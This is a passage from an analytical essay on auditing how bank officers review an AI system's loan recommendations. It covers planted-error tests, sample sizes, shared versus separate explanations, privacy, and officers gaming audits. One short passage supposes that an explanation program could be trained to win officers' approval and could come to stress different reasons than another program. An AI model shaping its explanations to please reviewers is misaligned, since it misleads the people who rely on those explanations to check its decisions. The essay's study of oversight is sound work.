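| h − f | 20 points | 20 points | 30 points |
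| Approval rate | 76% | 86% | 79% |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 144 | 156 | 154 |

A bank that went by approval rates or the number of correct decisions would choose the short sentence. Only f and the count of errors found show that the short sentence lets more wrong refusals through. Approval rates in real work are just as ambiguous. For example, an outside audit mentioned in the EDPS briefing found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

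Satisfaction scores can be misleading. In the 2021 meal experiment, the more people trusted the AI and liked using it, the worse they did when it was wrong. In the 2025 exercise experiment, people who felt more connected to the AI followed more of its wrong suggestions, although they were also more accurate overall. An empty phrase such as "applicable regulations" can raise affected people's ratings of fairness.

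The time people spend on an explanation is a poor measure of whether it helps them judge a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people took much longer to respond to the most persuasive explanations, but they distinguished best between right and wrong predictions when they saw no explanation.

The example is too small for firm conclusions. With 40 wrong cases per version, the gap between accepting 70% and 55% of them could easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap that size, the bank would need about 160 wrong cases per version. If it planted errors in only 1% of files, to match how rare they might be in ordinary work, it would need 16,000 files per version. A large bank could manage this over some months, but a small one would have to pool results with other banks.

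### One text, two texts or two systems

The officer and the applicant both benefit from a list of the data and its sources. The officer could also use the system's error rate, similar past cases and any warning signs of fraud, while the applicant needs plain language, the rule the bank applied and instructions for an appeal.

If the officer and the applicant read the same text, the applicant can challenge exactly what the officer saw. But a text that covers both readers' needs will be long, and a hurried officer may skim it. The officer may also refuse the application for a reason that isn't in the text, such as a suspicion about a payslip, and record it only in private notes. The shared text would then match the AI's recommendation but omit the real reason for the decision.

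The bank could instead write both texts from one record of the data, sources, model version, score, checks, both of the officer's judgements and the final reasons. The texts can still diverge if software leaves an entry out of one of them, if a language model drops a doubt while simplifying the wording, or if someone corrects the record after one text has gone out. To limit this, the bank could link every statement in either text to a numbered entry and log what it left out and why. An auditor could then look for reasons that appear in only one text.

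If separate systems produce the two explanations, they can emphasize different reasons even when both are accurate. Suppose the officer's screen uses SHAP and shows that missed payments account for −0.09 of the applicant's gap and income for −0.08. A different program writes her letter, which says that an income just over 38,000 euros would have been enough. The officer would think mainly about her payment record, while she would think only about her income. The explanations could diverge further if the bank trained one program to win officers' approval and the other to reduce appeals. A separate system is more useful for checking the decision independently than for writing a second explanation.

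It seems best to write two texts from one record, with the same list of data and sources in both. This is a judgement, because the experiments above tested only reviewers and did not compare these arrangements.

### Cost, secrecy, privacy and gaming

Checking takes time. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to every 1,000 cases, and some people won't wait. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested delayed advice in simulated medical emergencies, participants made about a third of their decisions before the advice appeared. A delay is less of a problem for a bank than for an emergency team, and the bank could limit the extra checks to refusals, though it would then learn little about loans it should not have made.

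Trade secrecy is a weak objection to an itemised notice, which lists someone's data without revealing the formula's weights. It is a stronger objection to letting people query the model, even with limits on their queries, but an auditor can inspect the model in confidence.

Protecting other people's privacy is harder because the entry that reveals the bank's mistake belongs to a stranger. The bank should give the applicant the type of debt, the date and perhaps the last digits of the account number. That would be enough for her to recognise that the debt isn't hers, without the stranger's name or address. Test files raise the same concern, so the bank should invent them or get consent from the people they describe.

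A list of data and sources could also help a fraudster learn what the bank checks. In fraud cases, the bank might reasonably withhold some warning signs from the applicant and show them to an independent reviewer. The risk of fraud wouldn't justify withholding ordinary payment records, since an honest applicant can't dispute an entry she can't see.

Officers may change their behaviour when they know about the audit. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that participants made concerned about their image followed an AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew it was 85% accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. An officer who wants to look independent might likewise reject good recommendations. Measuring h would reveal this, and officers would have less reason to do it if the bank used the results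 to improve its explanations rather than to discipline staff.

Officers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. Suppose they actually accept 70% of wrong recommendations, but recognise and reject 30% of the planted ones. The measured f would then be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The EDPS briefing describes a planted test used in airport security, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. Immediate feedback is good for training, but it also shows officers what a planted case looks like, so a bank that wants to measure f should delay it.

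The bank could also ask officers afterwards to guess which cases were tests, and distrust the results if they guess much better than chance. The most convincing test cases would probably be copies of past cases in which applicants' successful appeals exposed errors, with the personal details changed.
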